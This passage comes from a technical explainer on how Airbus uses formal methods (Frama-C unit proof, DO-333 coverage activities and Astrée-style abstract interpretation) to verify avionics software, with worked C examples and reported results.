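It does so by reading a 32-bit status register in the hardware, where only two bits matter. The busy bit, CB, is 1 while a transfer is in progress. The error bit, PE, is 1 if the hardware has detected a programming error that prevents the transfer. The contract has three behaviours:

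- if CB is 1, return BUSY;
- if CB is 0 and PE is 1, return ERROR;
- if both are 0, return OK.

The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once. The hardware can change the register at any moment, so a function that read it twice might combine the busy bit from one moment with the error bit from another. An ordinary postcondition compares only the states before and after the call, so it cannot express this requirement. The tools therefore replace each access to the register with a call to a function that records the access in a list. The contract requires the list to grow by exactly one entry, which must be a read of the register.

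With shorter names, the code amounts to this:

```c
status = channel->SR;
if (status & 0x04)         /* CB */
    result = BUSY;
else if (status & 0x10)    /* PE */
    result = ERROR;
else
    result = OK;
return result;
```

The numbers 0x04 and 0x10 are masks that each pick out one bit. Frama-C/WP proved the function correct without human help. Each branch returns the result the contract requires. In the first, CB is 1 and the result is BUSY. In the second, CB is 0, PE is 1 and the result is ERROR. In the third, both bits are 0 and the result is OK.

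Now suppose the programmer had made the two checks in the opposite order:

```c
if (status & 0x10)         /* PE */
    result = ERROR;
else if (status & 0x04)    /* CB */
    result = BUSY;
else
    result = OK;
```

Brahmi and colleagues describe traditional unit testing as dividing the inputs into classes and testing examples from each. A tester who took one typical input for each behaviour would try busy only, error only and neither.

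| CB | PE | Contract requires | Original code | Swapped code | Among the three tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | BUSY | BUSY | BUSY | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | ERROR | ERROR | ERROR | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | OK | OK | OK | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | BUSY | BUSY | **ERROR** | No |

The swapped code passes all three tests, and the tests exercise every branch. They also achieve MC/DC, the criterion for Level A, because each decision in this function contains only one condition. Measuring structural coverage therefore does not reveal that a case is missing.

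The proof fails because the first branch of the swapped code produces ERROR when PE is 1, but the contract requires BUSY whenever CB is 1. To complete the proof, the tool would have to show that CB and PE are never both 1, and nothing in the contract implies this. The unproved obligation identifies the input that violates the contract, where both are 1.

A careful tester could also have tried the fourth combination, since two bits have only four. The proof covers that combination even if the tester doesn't think of it. Trying every combination is impractical for functions with dozens of inputs.

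It is less clear whether the fourth combination, in which both bits are 1, can occur on the real hardware. According to the design, the error prevents a transfer, which suggests that the two bits exclude each other. But the design also says that software clears the error bit by writing a 1 to it, so an old error might still be showing when a later transfer begins. The proof covers every register value that the contract allows, whether or not the hardware can produce it. If an engineer added an assumption that the bits are never both 1, the swapped code would pass, and somebody would have to justify the assumption.

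The proof also assumes that the bit positions in the design are correct. An engineer copies the register's layout from the hardware data sheet into the design, with PE as bit 27 and CB as bit 29. The numbering starts from the most significant end, so CB has the mask 0x04. The DCSL compiler calculates the masks in the contract from this layout, while the programmer writes the masks in the code. If the programmer wrote 0x08 for CB by mistake, the masks would differ and the proof would fail. But if the engineer had misread the data sheet and declared CB as bit 28, and the programmer had followed the design, both masks would be 0x08. The proof would succeed even though the function would check a bit unrelated to transfers. Only a comparison with the data sheet or a run on the real hardware could reveal the error.

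### From experiment to the A380

Airbus began working on formal verification in 1996, according to Randimbivololona. By 1999 the company, then part of Aérospatiale Matra, was trying out Caveat, a proof tool for C developed by the CEA, France's atomic energy commission. It aimed to introduce proofs into real projects in 2001. Ordinary developers had to be able to use the tool, and proofs had to replace the most tedious and expensive tests instead of adding to them.

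Randimbivololona and colleagues described three trials on avionics code. In the first, a module calculated ten yes-or-no outputs from 32 inputs, using about 70 logic elements, some of which had memory. Caveat proved that at least one output was always on. If each input is also a yes-or-no value, the inputs have more than four billion possible combinations.

The second trial concerned a function that checks files before loading them into an on-board computer. The team wrote twenty properties, for example that loading must stop if a file name is longer than 49 characters, and Caveat proved all of them. The third trial concerned an earlier function, related to the DMA example, that converts bits from a hardware status register into predefined numbers. Its property was too complicated to write easily by hand, so the engineers had Caveat calculate part of the formula. Caveat could not read the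 function's table of constants at that time, so the engineers had to enter the values as a precondition.

The team reported a time saving of about 20%, but only for the file-checking function. They suggested that a large part of avionics software was similar enough to benefit too, but three hand-picked examples are weak evidence for that. The trials are more convincing evidence that non-specialists can use the method, since embedded software developers carried them out with only occasional help from specialists. The team judged that one week of training was enough.

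Transfer to the A380 projects began in 2001. Souyris and colleagues date the industrial use of Caveat from 2002, and the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems gives the same year for an A380 example that it says appears in DO-333. In 2003 unit proof became part of Airbus's normal set of verification techniques. *From 80% to 99%*, a later talk by CEA List researcher Correnson (2017), gives the dates 2005 and 2008 for Caveat's use at Airbus. The 2002 date is better supported because it comes from the engineers who introduced Caveat there.

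Airbus first used unit proof on a limited part of the A380's software, the self-test subsystem of the flight control computer, according to Randimbivololona's slides. It later used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A400M military transport and the A350. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, concluded from the A380 work that unit proof was "possible and competitive for a certain category of software". Unit proof was easier to introduce because it changed only detailed design and unit verification.

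### Replacing Caveat

By 2010 Caveat was becoming obsolete. It proved 96% of obligations automatically but handled aliasing poorly. Aliasing occurs when two pointers refer to the same memory, so a change made through one affects what the program reads through the other. The substitution rule gives wrong answers if the tool overlooks aliasing, and Airbus engineers had to check for it by manual review.

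The CEA offered Frama-C/WP as the successor. Airbus wanted it to take over the existing contracts and to exceed Caveat's 96%. In the first attempt, in 2011, Frama-C/WP proved fewer than half of the obligations automatically. For one function with 54 obligations, the automatic tools proved 24, and the CEA team proved the other 30 in Coq, a proof assistant in which a specialist guides the proof in detail. Airbus took this badly, as Correnson recounts in a comic dialogue. Its objection was reasonable, because the project depended on ordinary developers being able to complete the proofs.

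Part of the difficulty was that WP gave the solver too much information. In logic, an extra assumption can never make a true conclusion unprovable. In practice, solvers may get lost among irrelevant assumptions and run out of time. The CEA therefore wrote a program that simplifies each formula before it reaches Alt-Ergo. From 2014 three CEA researchers also worked through the remaining failures, one module at a time. Correnson gives results for fifteen Airbus modules:

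| Year | Proved automatically, unweighted average | Worst module |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 83% | 35% |
| 2014 | 96% | 81% |
| 2016 | 98% | 90% |

With some interactive work, thirteen of the modules reached 100% in 2016, and the other two reached 99% and 95%. Airbus already had Caveat contracts and proofs for these modules, so the table measures how well the new tool replaced Caveat and gives little indication of how much avionics software is suitable for proof. Airbus began to deploy the new tool in 2017, both for new projects and for those that had used Caveat.

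### Coverage and cost

Airbus adopted Frama-C/WP as part of a wider programme called New Ways of Working, which aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018, when two medium-sized projects were using the new process, Brahmi and colleagues reported three estimates:

- unit proof could verify about 90% of the implementation;
- about 90% of the proofs were automatic, once engineers had supplied the loop invariants;
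- tools generated about 80% of the design, code and unit verification data.

The last figure came from the component containing the DMA function, where people wrote 22% of the data by hand. Brahmi and colleagues called it a small but real example.

They had no definite measurements of productivity. They wrote that the 75% target had not been met, but that they were very confident of a "productivity gain of 50%" in the design and unit verification phases. This could mean that engineers produce 50% more in the same time, which would cut the cost of a given piece of work by a third, or that the work takes half the effort, which would cut the cost by half. Either way, the saving was a forecast and applied only to those two phases.

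Jean Souyris of Airbus presented fuller results in January 2020, after two years of use. The slides, *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019), covered three new avionics products and about 60 developers. Airbus had verified 98.5% of the products' 3,315 C functions by unit proof. Engineers had to write loop invariants for 336 functions (10%) and complete some of the proofs interactively for 75 (2.3%).

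The 98.5% figure excludes 230 routines in assembly language, which Airbus tests instead. With these included, unit proof covered about 92% of all routines, close to the 2018 estimate. This result is much stronger than that of the 1999 trials because it covers whole products and the work of dozens of developers. However, Airbus had designed the new software with proof in mind, so unit proof might not cover the same share of older code.

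By then the process was mandatory for every new avionics product that Airbus developed in-house. The certification authority had accepted the projects' plans, and the projects were on schedule. However, the authority accepts plans early in certification, and the first products were not yet finished.

The slides also list some problems. Developers needed twelve days of training, compared with the one week estimated in 1999, although the new course covered the whole process and not just the proof tool. Turning informal requirements into a formal design took more effort than expected for some modules. Some developers split their code into too many small functions, and others wrote the code before the contract. A contract based on finished code may repeat the code's mistakes, and the proof will then succeed despite them. Airbus planned stricter process checks and better checklists for reviewers.

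Souyris reported that the expected benefits had appeared, but gave no figure for cost. Moy and Ledinot had claimed in 2013 that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because of maintenance, since the tools can rerun the proof automatically when a programmer changes a function. They gave no figure for Airbus either. According to the 2020 slides, a complete account would follow once the first products were finished.

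## What replaces structural coverage when a proof replaces tests?

Structural coverage shows which parts of a program the tests never exercised. A proof doesn't run the program, so there is no coverage to measure. But proved software can still have missing requirements, or code that doesn't trace to any requirement, and measuring coverage is one of the main ways to find both. DO-333 replaces the measurement with four other activities.

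### What structural coverage is for

Brown and colleagues write that the purpose of measuring coverage is to find gaps in the tests, inadequate requirements, and dead or deactivated code. Dead code is in the program by mistake and can never run. Deactivated code is there on purpose but doesn't run in the current configuration, for example because it supports equipment found only on another aircraft model.

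Suppose a coverage tool reports that no test reached the branch that stops the fuel pump when the gauge reads negative. A tester may have forgotten a robustness test. The programmer may have added the branch as a precaution that no requirement mentions, in which case the team has to write the missing requirement or delete the code. Or an earlier check may reject negative readings, so nothing can reach the branch. The tool reports only the gap, and an engineer has to find the cause.

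The engineer could close the coverage gap by writing a test for that branch, but this would hide a missing requirement. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022) therefore advises deriving test cases from the requirements at levels A to D. DO-178C requires engineers to analyse structural coverage, but doesn't require them to derive tests from the code's structure.

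The coverage criterion depends on the software level. Level D has none. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision, such as the one in an "if" statement, to come out both true and false. Level A adds MC/DC, which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

For example, suppose the pump should run if there is enough fuel and either the pilot has switched it on or an automatic system has requested it. This decision has three conditions, so there are eight combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

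| Test | Enough fuel | Switched on | Automatic request | Pump runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the fuel, tests 1 and 3 only in the switch, and tests 3 and 4 only in the automatic request. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition independently affects it. A decision with n conditions usually needs n + 1 tests. With 20 conditions, that is 21 tests instead of more than a million.

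MC/DC keeps the number of tests manageable, but it doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. Suppose the programmer wrote code that runs the pump only if exactly one of the switch and the automatic request is on. All four tests still pass and achieve MC/DC on the faulty code. The pump wrongly stops when both are on, one of the four combinations the tests leave out.

### Why coverage cannot measure a proof

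A proof would cover all eight combinations even if it showed nothing useful. For example, every function satisfies a contract whose postcondition is "true", yet the weakest-precondition calculation still goes through every path in the code. If structural coverage were calculated for proofs, this empty contract would score the same 100% as a perfect one. Brown and colleagues conclude that MC/DC and similar measures are "not meaningful for analyzing the sufficiency of a formal analysis".

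For a proof, the important questions are whether the contract requires enough and whether the code does anything beyond it. One of the key issues Cofer named for the supplement was what the equivalent of MC/DC would be if analysis replaces unit testing. The answer was a set of four checks rather than another coverage percentage. One part of conventional coverage analysis carries over directly, in that each requirement needs a formal analysis case where it would otherwise need a test case.

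Brown and colleagues described the four checks as objectives in the 2010 draft. According to AdaCore, the checks are activities in the published supplement and serve objectives FM5 to FM8 of Table FM.A-7. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) says that a team can meet these objectives with a combination of proofs and reviews.

A small function can illustrate all four. It reads the fuel quantity q, in whole kilograms, and sets a pump command and a warning light. An engineer writes this contract:

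- if q < 50, the pump is OFF and the light is ON;
- if q > 50, the pump is ON and the light is OFF.

### Complete coverage of each requirement

A proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, so the team has to verify those assumptions. Suppose a function converts a fuel gauge's raw signal into kilograms, and its proof assumes a value between 0 and 4,095 because the gauge sends 12 bits. If a replacement gauge sends 65,535 to report a broken wire, the proof does not cover that value, and the function might return a large quantity for an empty tank.

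Tools can check some assumptions, for example by proving that each calling function respects the precondition of the function it calls. But a person has to justify an assumption about the outside world, such as the range of a sensor. AdaCore writes that the assumptions in SPARK are easy to identify because they are typically assertions in the code that the tool could not prove. The team then verifies them by tests or reviews. An assumption about the hardware is easier to miss because it may not appear in the code.

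### Completeness of the set of requirements

The contract above has no case for q = 50, so the proof would succeed whatever the code did at that value. A tool can find the omission by trying to prove that every q is either below or above 50. If the cases were instead q ≤ 50 and q ≥ 50, both would apply at 50 and require opposite commands. Moy and Ledinot explain that it is enough to check that the cases cover all inputs and do not overlap.

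The requirements must also specify every output. Suppose the engineer corrects the second case to q ≥ 50 but leaves the light out of it. The light could then stay on after the tank has been refilled. A simple text check can find any case that omits an output, but it would miss a case that includes the light without fixing its value, for example by requiring only that it is ON or OFF. A reviewer therefore has to read the contracts as well.

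Neither check can find a requirement that nobody thought of. If the pump should also stop during a fire but the function doesn't receive a fire signal, its contract can be complete for all its inputs and still be inadequate.

When a team finds that its requirements are incomplete, it has to add the missing ones. Brown and colleagues note that these should generally not be derived requirements, so they should trace to higher-level requirements. If the team could not demonstrate completeness, the 2010 draft required it to go back to structural coverage analysis, and therefore to testing.

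### Absence of unintended data flow

With the contract corrected, the programmer writes this code:

```c
if (q < 50) {
    pump = OFF;
    light = ON;
    faults = faults + 1;
} else {
    pump = ON;
    light = OFF;
    if (q < 20)
        pump = OFF;
}
```

No requirement mentions the variable `faults`. A proof that covers only the pump and the light succeeds, but another function might shut down the computer when `faults` reaches 100.

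A data-flow analysis finds unintended code by comparing the variables that the code reads and writes with those the design allows. It also checks which inputs affect which outputs, so it would report a warning light that depended on the cabin temperature. The team then adds a missing requirement or removes the code.

The analysis does not check what the function calculates from the permitted inputs. If the design allowed the function to change `faults`, the tool would accept code that added two to it instead of one. Only a contract specifying the new value would reveal the mistake.

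### Detection of extraneous code

Extraneous code, which includes dead code, is code the team cannot trace to any requirement. In the example, the last "if" is dead because q is at least 50 whenever the program reaches it. The proof succeeds because no input can trigger the wrong command. If the project used tests instead, measuring coverage would show that the last assignment never ran.

A tool could easily find this mistake, but DO-333 requires the search for extraneous code to use "review or analysis (other than formal)", as Moy and Ledinot quote it. They explain that no practical tool can find every case. For example, code that runs only if x − x > 5 is dead, but a tool that tracks only the range of each value may treat it as reachable. To catch all dead code, a tool would have to raise so many false alarms that it would be useless. Because practical tools miss some dead code, they are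 unsound for this purpose and cannot provide the evidence on their own.

The review is smaller if the team has already completed the other three activities. If the contract specifies every output for every input, and the data-flow analysis has found no other outputs, any code that can run affects the results only as specified. The reviewer mainly has to look for code that cannot run.

This reasoning does not exclude code that runs without affecting the results, such as a loop that calculates a number and discards it. Such code would pass all the checks on outputs, even though it wastes processor time and traces to no requirement. AdaCore's tools could help find it by reporting assignments whose values the program never uses.

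### Airbus's argument

Moy and Ledinot set out how Airbus's unit proof satisfies each of the four activities. The division of work between tools and people was as follows:

| Activity | What the tools do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of each requirement | Prove each property for all inputs | Write each requirement as a property and make sure that every assumption has been verified |
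| Completeness of requirements | Check that each contract specifies a behaviour for all possible inputs | Review whether each contract gives an accurate value for every output in every condition |
| Data flow | Extract the data flow from the C code | Compare it with the data flow in the design |
| Extraneous code | Prove all the code that can run against the low-level requirements | Review the source code independently for unreachable code |

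The completeness check is useful only if the contract lists the right inputs and outputs. The data flow comparison also supports the completeness argument by showing that the code uses the data the designers intended.

The manual review for unreachable code has a narrower purpose than an ordinary code review, because the proof has already shown that each function calculates the right result. Moy and Ledinot write that the details of the review vary from project to project.

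Airbus has since automated more of this work. Brahmi and colleagues report that the compiler for the company's contract language now calculates the expected data flow from the low-level requirements, and a tool called Fan-C checks the code against it. Astrée verifies some of the assumptions behind the proofs, for example that pointers received from outside a function are valid and refer to separate memory. When Airbus tests a function instead of proving it, it still uses the proof tool to check that the function's contract is complete. This should help testers, because an input case missing from the contract could otherwise lead to a missing test.

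### Can formal methods find unintended functions?

Joyce doubted that the four activities would be practical. He said in a 2011 talk that people did not commonly use formal methods to detect unintended functionality, and that it was unclear how the tools then available could do so. He warned that if nothing replaced the investigation of coverage gaps, a company might have to test almost as much as it would without proofs.

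The argument from Moy and Ledinot is a good reply for unit proof, because an engineer can list all the inputs and outputs of a single C function and the tools can check that list against the code. In one respect, this is better than structural coverage. Any test with a low fuel quantity executes the line that changes `faults`, so coverage measurement shows no gap there, and tests that check only the pump and the light pass. The data-flow analysis would still find the extra write.

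Joyce's concern remains serious for proofs about a whole program. A proof that the program never enters a particular error state does not restrict what else the program does. To use the Airbus argument at this level, a team would have to specify every output of the complete software under every condition. Airbus still relies on tests here, so its argument doesn't show that such a specification is practical.

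### Mixing proofs and tests

Most projects cannot prove everything, so they need to combine proof with testing. Joyce quotes the drafting group's conclusion that it was practical to establish coverage for a component by formal methods or by testing, "but not a combination of the two". A team that used any testing to show that the object code complied with its requirements had to measure structural coverage in the conventional way. The group allowed that someone might later find a practical way to combine the methods.

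The effect of this rule depends on what counts as a component. Suppose a team has proved 99 of 100 functions and tested the other one. If all 100 count as one component, the team also needs enough tests to cover the structure of the 99 proved functions, so the proofs save little testing. If each function counts as its own component, only the tested function needs structural coverage.

Accounts of the published supplement do not settle whether a proof can replace structural coverage analysis for only part of a component. Under AbsInt's strict reading, a low-level test of one function means the entire component needs coverage analysis. The official rationale for the supplement, reprinted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1053 Use of Supplements Clarifications* (2020), allows formal methods for all or part of a verification step, and for all or part of the system, but does not specify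 how small a part can be.

Airbus applies the rule to individual functions. Brahmi and colleagues describe a "mixability" file that ensures that every function is either proved correct or tested to the structural coverage criterion for its software level. Airbus can therefore use different methods for functions in the same module, which is more permissive than AbsInt's reading. The authority accepted the plans for Airbus's new products, which combine proved C functions with tested assembly routines, so it seems to have accepted this approach, at least in principle.

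Even when each function is verified by only one method, the calls between proved and tested functions need attention. *Integrating Formal Program Verification with Testing* (Comar, Kanig and Moy, 2012) studies this problem in Hi-Lite, a research project on C and Ada programs, to determine when combining proof and testing is at least as strong as testing alone.

Suppose a tested function calls the earlier pump function with a counter of 50, which is outside the range that the proof assumes. Hi-Lite addressed this by using contracts that the program can evaluate as it runs. During the caller's tests, the program checks the pump function's precondition at each call and reports that 50 is out of range.

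The same method works when a proved function calls a tested one. The proof assumes that the tested function satisfies its postcondition, so that function's tests have to check the postcondition. In both cases, the tests check the assumption only for the tested inputs, so the combination is weaker than proving both functions.

Other assumptions are not written in the contracts. For example, the proof may assume that parameters have values their types allow, and that there is no aliasing. The tested code has to respect these assumptions too, so Hi-Lite restricted the language features that code could use.

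Comar and colleagues demonstrated the proof side on a banking database of fewer than 1,000 lines. Their tool automatically proved all 17 preconditions at calls and all 7 postconditions. The example is small and is not avionics software. According to Military Embedded Systems, Hi-Lite produced the first tools that could integrate testing and formal verification for Ada and C. AdaCore now recommends deciding during design which components to prove and which to test.

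Comar and colleagues also considered proving some requirements of a function and testing the others. This is harder, because neither kind of coverage then applies to the whole function. *Verification Coverage for Combining Test and Proof*, by Le, Correnson and colleagues, gives the example of a C function that converts an input signal into an output signal and has twelve specifications. Frama-C/WP proved eleven of them automatically but failed on the last because of floating-point arithmetic. Under the existing rules, an engineer would have to complete the proof by hand or abandon the proofs and test the whole function, which would take at least ten test cases.

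Le and colleagues propose a coverage measure that works for both tests and proofs. A tool makes a small change to one piece of the code, for example replacing an instruction that returns the error code −6 with one that returns 0. If a specification is true for the original code but false for the changed version, that piece of code helps satisfy the specification. Either a failing test or a proof can show that the specification is false for the changed version. A failed attempt to prove the specification is not enough, since it might still be true.

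Verification is complete when the team has verified every specification and linked every piece of code to at least one. The engineer could then keep the eleven proofs and add only the tests needed for the remaining specification and the code that affects it. This measure would also expose the empty contract "true", because no change to the code could make it false. But the measure is not one of the four activities in DO-333, so an applicant would have to persuade the authority to accept it.

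## What does Airbus use abstract interpretation for, and does it replace tests?

Airbus uses tools based on abstract interpretation to check that programs finish in time, have enough memory to run, and never overflow in arithmetic. A unit proof can show that a C function calculates the right result, but it can't show the first two properties, and it assumes the third. Each tool looks for one fixed kind of property, such as a limit on execution time, so engineers don't write a contract for each function. This makes the analysis automatic enough for complete programs.

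### How a tool analyses a loop

Suppose a program takes ten readings from a fuel gauge and counts how many are below 50 kg:

```c
i = 0;
k = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    if (read_gauge() < 50)
        k = k + 1;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The simplest tool works through the program using a range in place of each value. Before the loop, i is 0, so its range is [0, 0]. After one pass, i is 1. At the test at the top of the loop, i may be either 0 or 1, so the tool merges them into the range [0, 1]. This merge is called a join, and it gives the smallest range that contains both inputs. A join can add values that never occur. For example, joining [0, 0] and [5, 5] gives [0, 5], which also contains 1, 2, 3 and 4.

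Another pass gives [0, 2], and the next gives [0, 3]. The tool could continue for all ten passes, but the main loop of a flight control program may run millions of times. The tool therefore uses widening. If a bound keeps growing, the tool raises it to the largest value the variable can hold. For a 32-bit integer, the range becomes [0, 2147483647].

The tool then checks whether another pass would add new values. Inside the loop, the test i < 10 reduces the range to [0, 9], and adding one gives [1, 10]. These values are already in the widened range, so that range covers every iteration.

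The widened range is correct but much too large. Narrowing recovers some of the lost precision. At the loop test, i is either 0, its initial value, or between 1 and 10, its value after a pass, so the tool can reduce the range to [0, 10]. After the loop, i < 10 must be false, so i is exactly 10.

| Step | Range of i at the loop test |
|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] |
| Join after one pass | [0, 1] |
| Widening | [0, 2147483647] |
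| Narrowing | [0, 10] |

For k, widening again gives [0, 2147483647], but narrowing doesn't reduce this range because the loop test limits only i. The tool therefore warns that k + 1 may overflow. This is a false alarm, since ten readings can't produce a count above 10.

To remove the alarm, the tool has to keep a different kind of information. Specialists call each kind an abstract domain. The interval domain used so far keeps a separate range for each variable. The octagon domain also keeps limits on the sum or difference of two variables, such as k − i ≤ 0. This limit holds at the start, when both are 0, and continues to hold because each pass adds one to i and at most one to k. Inside the loop, i is at most 9, so k is at most 9 before the addition and at most 10 after it, which removes the alarm.

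As in the earlier division example, the tool is sound because it considers every state the program can reach, and it raises false alarms because it also considers some that the program can't. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) explains that a more precise domain can reduce the false alarms but requires more computation. Even octagons require too much computation to use everywhere, so Astrée, an analysis tool used at Airbus, applies them only to selected groups of variables.

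### Execution time and stack memory

aiT and StackAnalyzer, both from AbsInt, were among the first formal tools that Airbus moved into its avionics teams after 2001. Both analyse the compiled program.

aiT calculates an upper limit on the time each task can take, using a model of the hardware. Souyris and colleagues explain that Airbus fixes the order of tasks in its most critical programs at design time. Showing that such a program meets its deadlines is then almost entirely a matter of finding a safe time limit for each task.

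Suppose the fuel pump task has 5 milliseconds to run. The slowest test takes 3.1 milliseconds, and aiT calculates an upper limit of 4.2. The true worst case is somewhere between these figures, so the task will always finish in time. If the task had only 4 milliseconds, the tests would still pass, but the analysis would no longer show that the task was fast enough. Over-approximation here produces an overestimate instead of a false alarm, which can force a company to reserve processor time that the program never uses. Souyris and colleagues give no figures for how large aiT's overestimates are.

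StackAnalyzer calculates an upper limit on the size of each task's stack, the memory that holds the local data of the functions currently running. Suppose a task needs 100 bytes and calls function A, which needs 200. A then calls either B, which needs 300, or C, which needs 500. The limit is 800 bytes, but tests that never reach C would show a maximum of 600. Airbus fixes the size of each stack when it builds the program, and a task that exceeds its allocation causes an exception in flight. A further calculation combines the limits for all the tasks and accounts for interrupts and operating system calls.

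StackAnalyzer's analysis depends on which functions can call which others. This is hard to determine when the program calls a function through a pointer, because the address isn't fixed in the code. Brahmi and colleagues report that Astrée works out the possible functions from the C source and passes the list to StackAnalyzer.

### Data flow and rounding errors

Fan-C, the data-flow checker that Airbus uses alongside unit proof, is a plug-in for the Frama-C platform. In the newer process, it also helps automate the review of source code against the software architecture.

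Fluctuat, from the CEA, analyses rounding errors. A computer stores floating-point numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so a program that counted in ones would get stuck there. No overflow occurs, so a search for run-time errors would not find the problem. Fluctuat calculates a range for each result and for its difference from the result of exact arithmetic. It also helps the engineer find the operation that caused a large error.

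Airbus engineers traditionally ran special tests on the hardware and analysed the precision of every floating-point operation by hand. According to Souyris and colleagues, Fluctuat automates the manual analysis. Airbus applies it more narrowly than Astrée, to libraries of basic operations and short chains of calculations rather than complete programs. For example, Airbus uses it to check a formula that approximates a square root, where the approximation adds its own error to the rounding error.

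### Astrée on flight control software

Astrée analyses C source code to prove that it contains no run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow, access outside an array or use of an invalid pointer. Some of these errors stop the program at once, but others are harder to notice. For example, a write outside an array can change unrelated data long before anything visibly fails.

Researchers began with a general interval analyser and adapted it to flight control programs. They examined its false alarms one at a time and added the information it lacked. For example, these programs contain digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining each new reading with earlier results. Intervals and octagons couldn't tightly bound the filters' output, so the researchers added a domain designed for filters.

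Another domain uses the program's clock to bound the values of counters. The main loop repeats at fixed intervals and can't run for longer than a flight, so engineers can set a maximum number of cycles. In one Airbus analysis, they set it at 3.6 million, or ten hours if each cycle takes 10 milliseconds. A counter that increases by one per cycle therefore stays far below the limit of a 32-bit integer.

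Delmas and Souyris (2007) describe how Airbus engineers applied Astrée to a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours on a 2.6 GHz PC, and the first produced 467 alarms.

Many of these alarms came from a small block of code called SYNC, which the program used repeatedly. In one place its input had a range of about 12,000, but the tool calculated an output range 200 times as wide. That output later fed another copy of SYNC, where the range grew until the tool reported a possible overflow. The tool was widening too often. The engineers could not correct this themselves, so Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often. With that option, the number of alarms fell to 327.

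Most of the remaining alarms involved a function that estimates values between the entries of a table. It divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Suppose the table contains 0, 10 and 25. The lower neighbour is 0 or 10, and the upper is 10 or 25. If the tool treats the two ranges separately, it subtracts [0, 10] from [10, 25] and gets [0, 25], which includes zero, so it reports a possible division by zero. But the function never subtracts an entry from itself, and the only possible differences are 10 − 0 = 10 and 25 − 10 = 15.

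The engineers added an instruction that made Astrée analyse each position in the table separately, a technique called partitioning. This removed the alarms in the function and many others that depended on its results, leaving 11.

At least one of the 11 was a real error. With shorter names, the code was:

```c
if (PM1 < 25 || PM2 < 25)
    s = 9216.0;
else
    s = 460800.0 / (PM1 + PM2);
```

The program can still divide by zero, even though it first checks that both values are at least 25. PM1 and PM2 are volatile inputs, which can change at any moment, and the code reads them once for the check and again for the division, so both could be zero by the second reading. The contract in the earlier data transfer example guards against this kind of mistake by requiring the function to read its register exactly once.

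*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas, 2007) describes a less serious true alarm in what appears to be the same program. One line added two constants and stored the result, 3,090,427,953, in a signed integer whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. Most compilers would handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard leaves the result to each compiler. A true alarm therefore doesn't always mean that the aircraft would have malfunctioned.

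Both papers report that an industrial user who was not an expert in the tool reduced false alarms to zero. This is good evidence that the method works on real flight control software. However, Astrée's developers had designed the tool for this family of programs, and they modified it again during the study.

A second program in the study by Delmas and Souyris was less typical, as it formatted messages and did little floating-point arithmetic. A table of 52 entries gave the starting points and lengths of lists. The largest starting point was 1,117 and the greatest length was 342, but no entry had both. Astrée combined the two maximums and reported that the program might read as far as position 1,458, well beyond the valid data. Partitioning let the octagon domain find a much tighter limit on the sum of starting point and length, but the alarm remained until Astrée's developers improved the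 exchange of information between the octagon domain and another domain. Delmas and Souyris concluded that a company using such a tool needs close, continuing support from its supplier.

### Why engineers must investigate every alarm

Astrée's guarantee is easy to use when there are no alarms. If some remain, engineers have to examine each one, because an error in one place can hide another. Delmas and Souyris give an example in which an array `t` has four elements and i is between 0 and 10:

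```c
x = 1;
t[i] = 0;
y = 1 / x;
```

Astrée reports that the second line may write outside the array. It then continues the analysis as if the program had stopped in those cases, because the C standard doesn't define what happens next. It raises no alarm about the division, since x is 1. But on a real computer, the bad write might change x to 0, and the third line would then divide by zero. An engineer who dismissed the first alarm would miss the second error.

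For the same reason, even if an analysis is precise enough to raise alarms on only 0.1% of a program's lines, there is no proof that the program is free from run-time errors until someone has resolved those alarms.

### Programs with several threads

The original Astrée could not analyse programs with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory. One thread can interrupt another at almost any point, so the instructions can run in far too many different orders to examine each one separately. Airbus uses multithreaded programs for less critical functions, including cockpit displays.

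Miné and Delmas tested an extension called AstréeA. AstréeA first analyses each thread alone and records which values the thread may write to shared variables. It then analyses every thread again, allowing for the values that the others may have written. This can reveal new behaviour that produces new values, so the tool repeats the process until nothing changes.

They applied it to two Level C cockpit applications, one of them in two versions:

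| Program | Lines of C | Run time | Alarms | Lines without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First application | 2.1 million | 24 hours | 1,095 | 99.94% |
| Second application, earlier version | 1.9 million | 154 hours | 8,573 | 99.56% |
| Second application, later version | 2.2 million | 160 hours | 10,735 | 99.52% |

Researchers analysed the first application and spent more effort adapting the tool to it. Early experiments had produced more than 12,000 alarms. Airbus engineers, one of whom had never used AstréeA, analysed the second application, so their results are a better guide to what an ordinary project could expect. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, the 8,573 alarms would take about 1,400 hours.

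Run time depended on more than program size. Engineers also analysed two much smaller programs, of about 32,000 and 33,000 lines. One analysis took 50 minutes and the other took 35 hours. In both programs, about 97% of the lines were free of alarms.

These analyses fall short of the 2007 result because none proved a whole program free from run-time errors, but they showed that a sound tool could analyze two million lines of multithreaded code. The extension has since become part of the main tool. *Taking Static Analysis to the Next Level* describes a version of Astrée that reports both run-time errors and data races, in which threads access the same data without proper protection. Airbus's slides from January 2020 list data races among the errors that Astrée checks for in complete products, but give no alarm counts.

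### Which tools earn credit?

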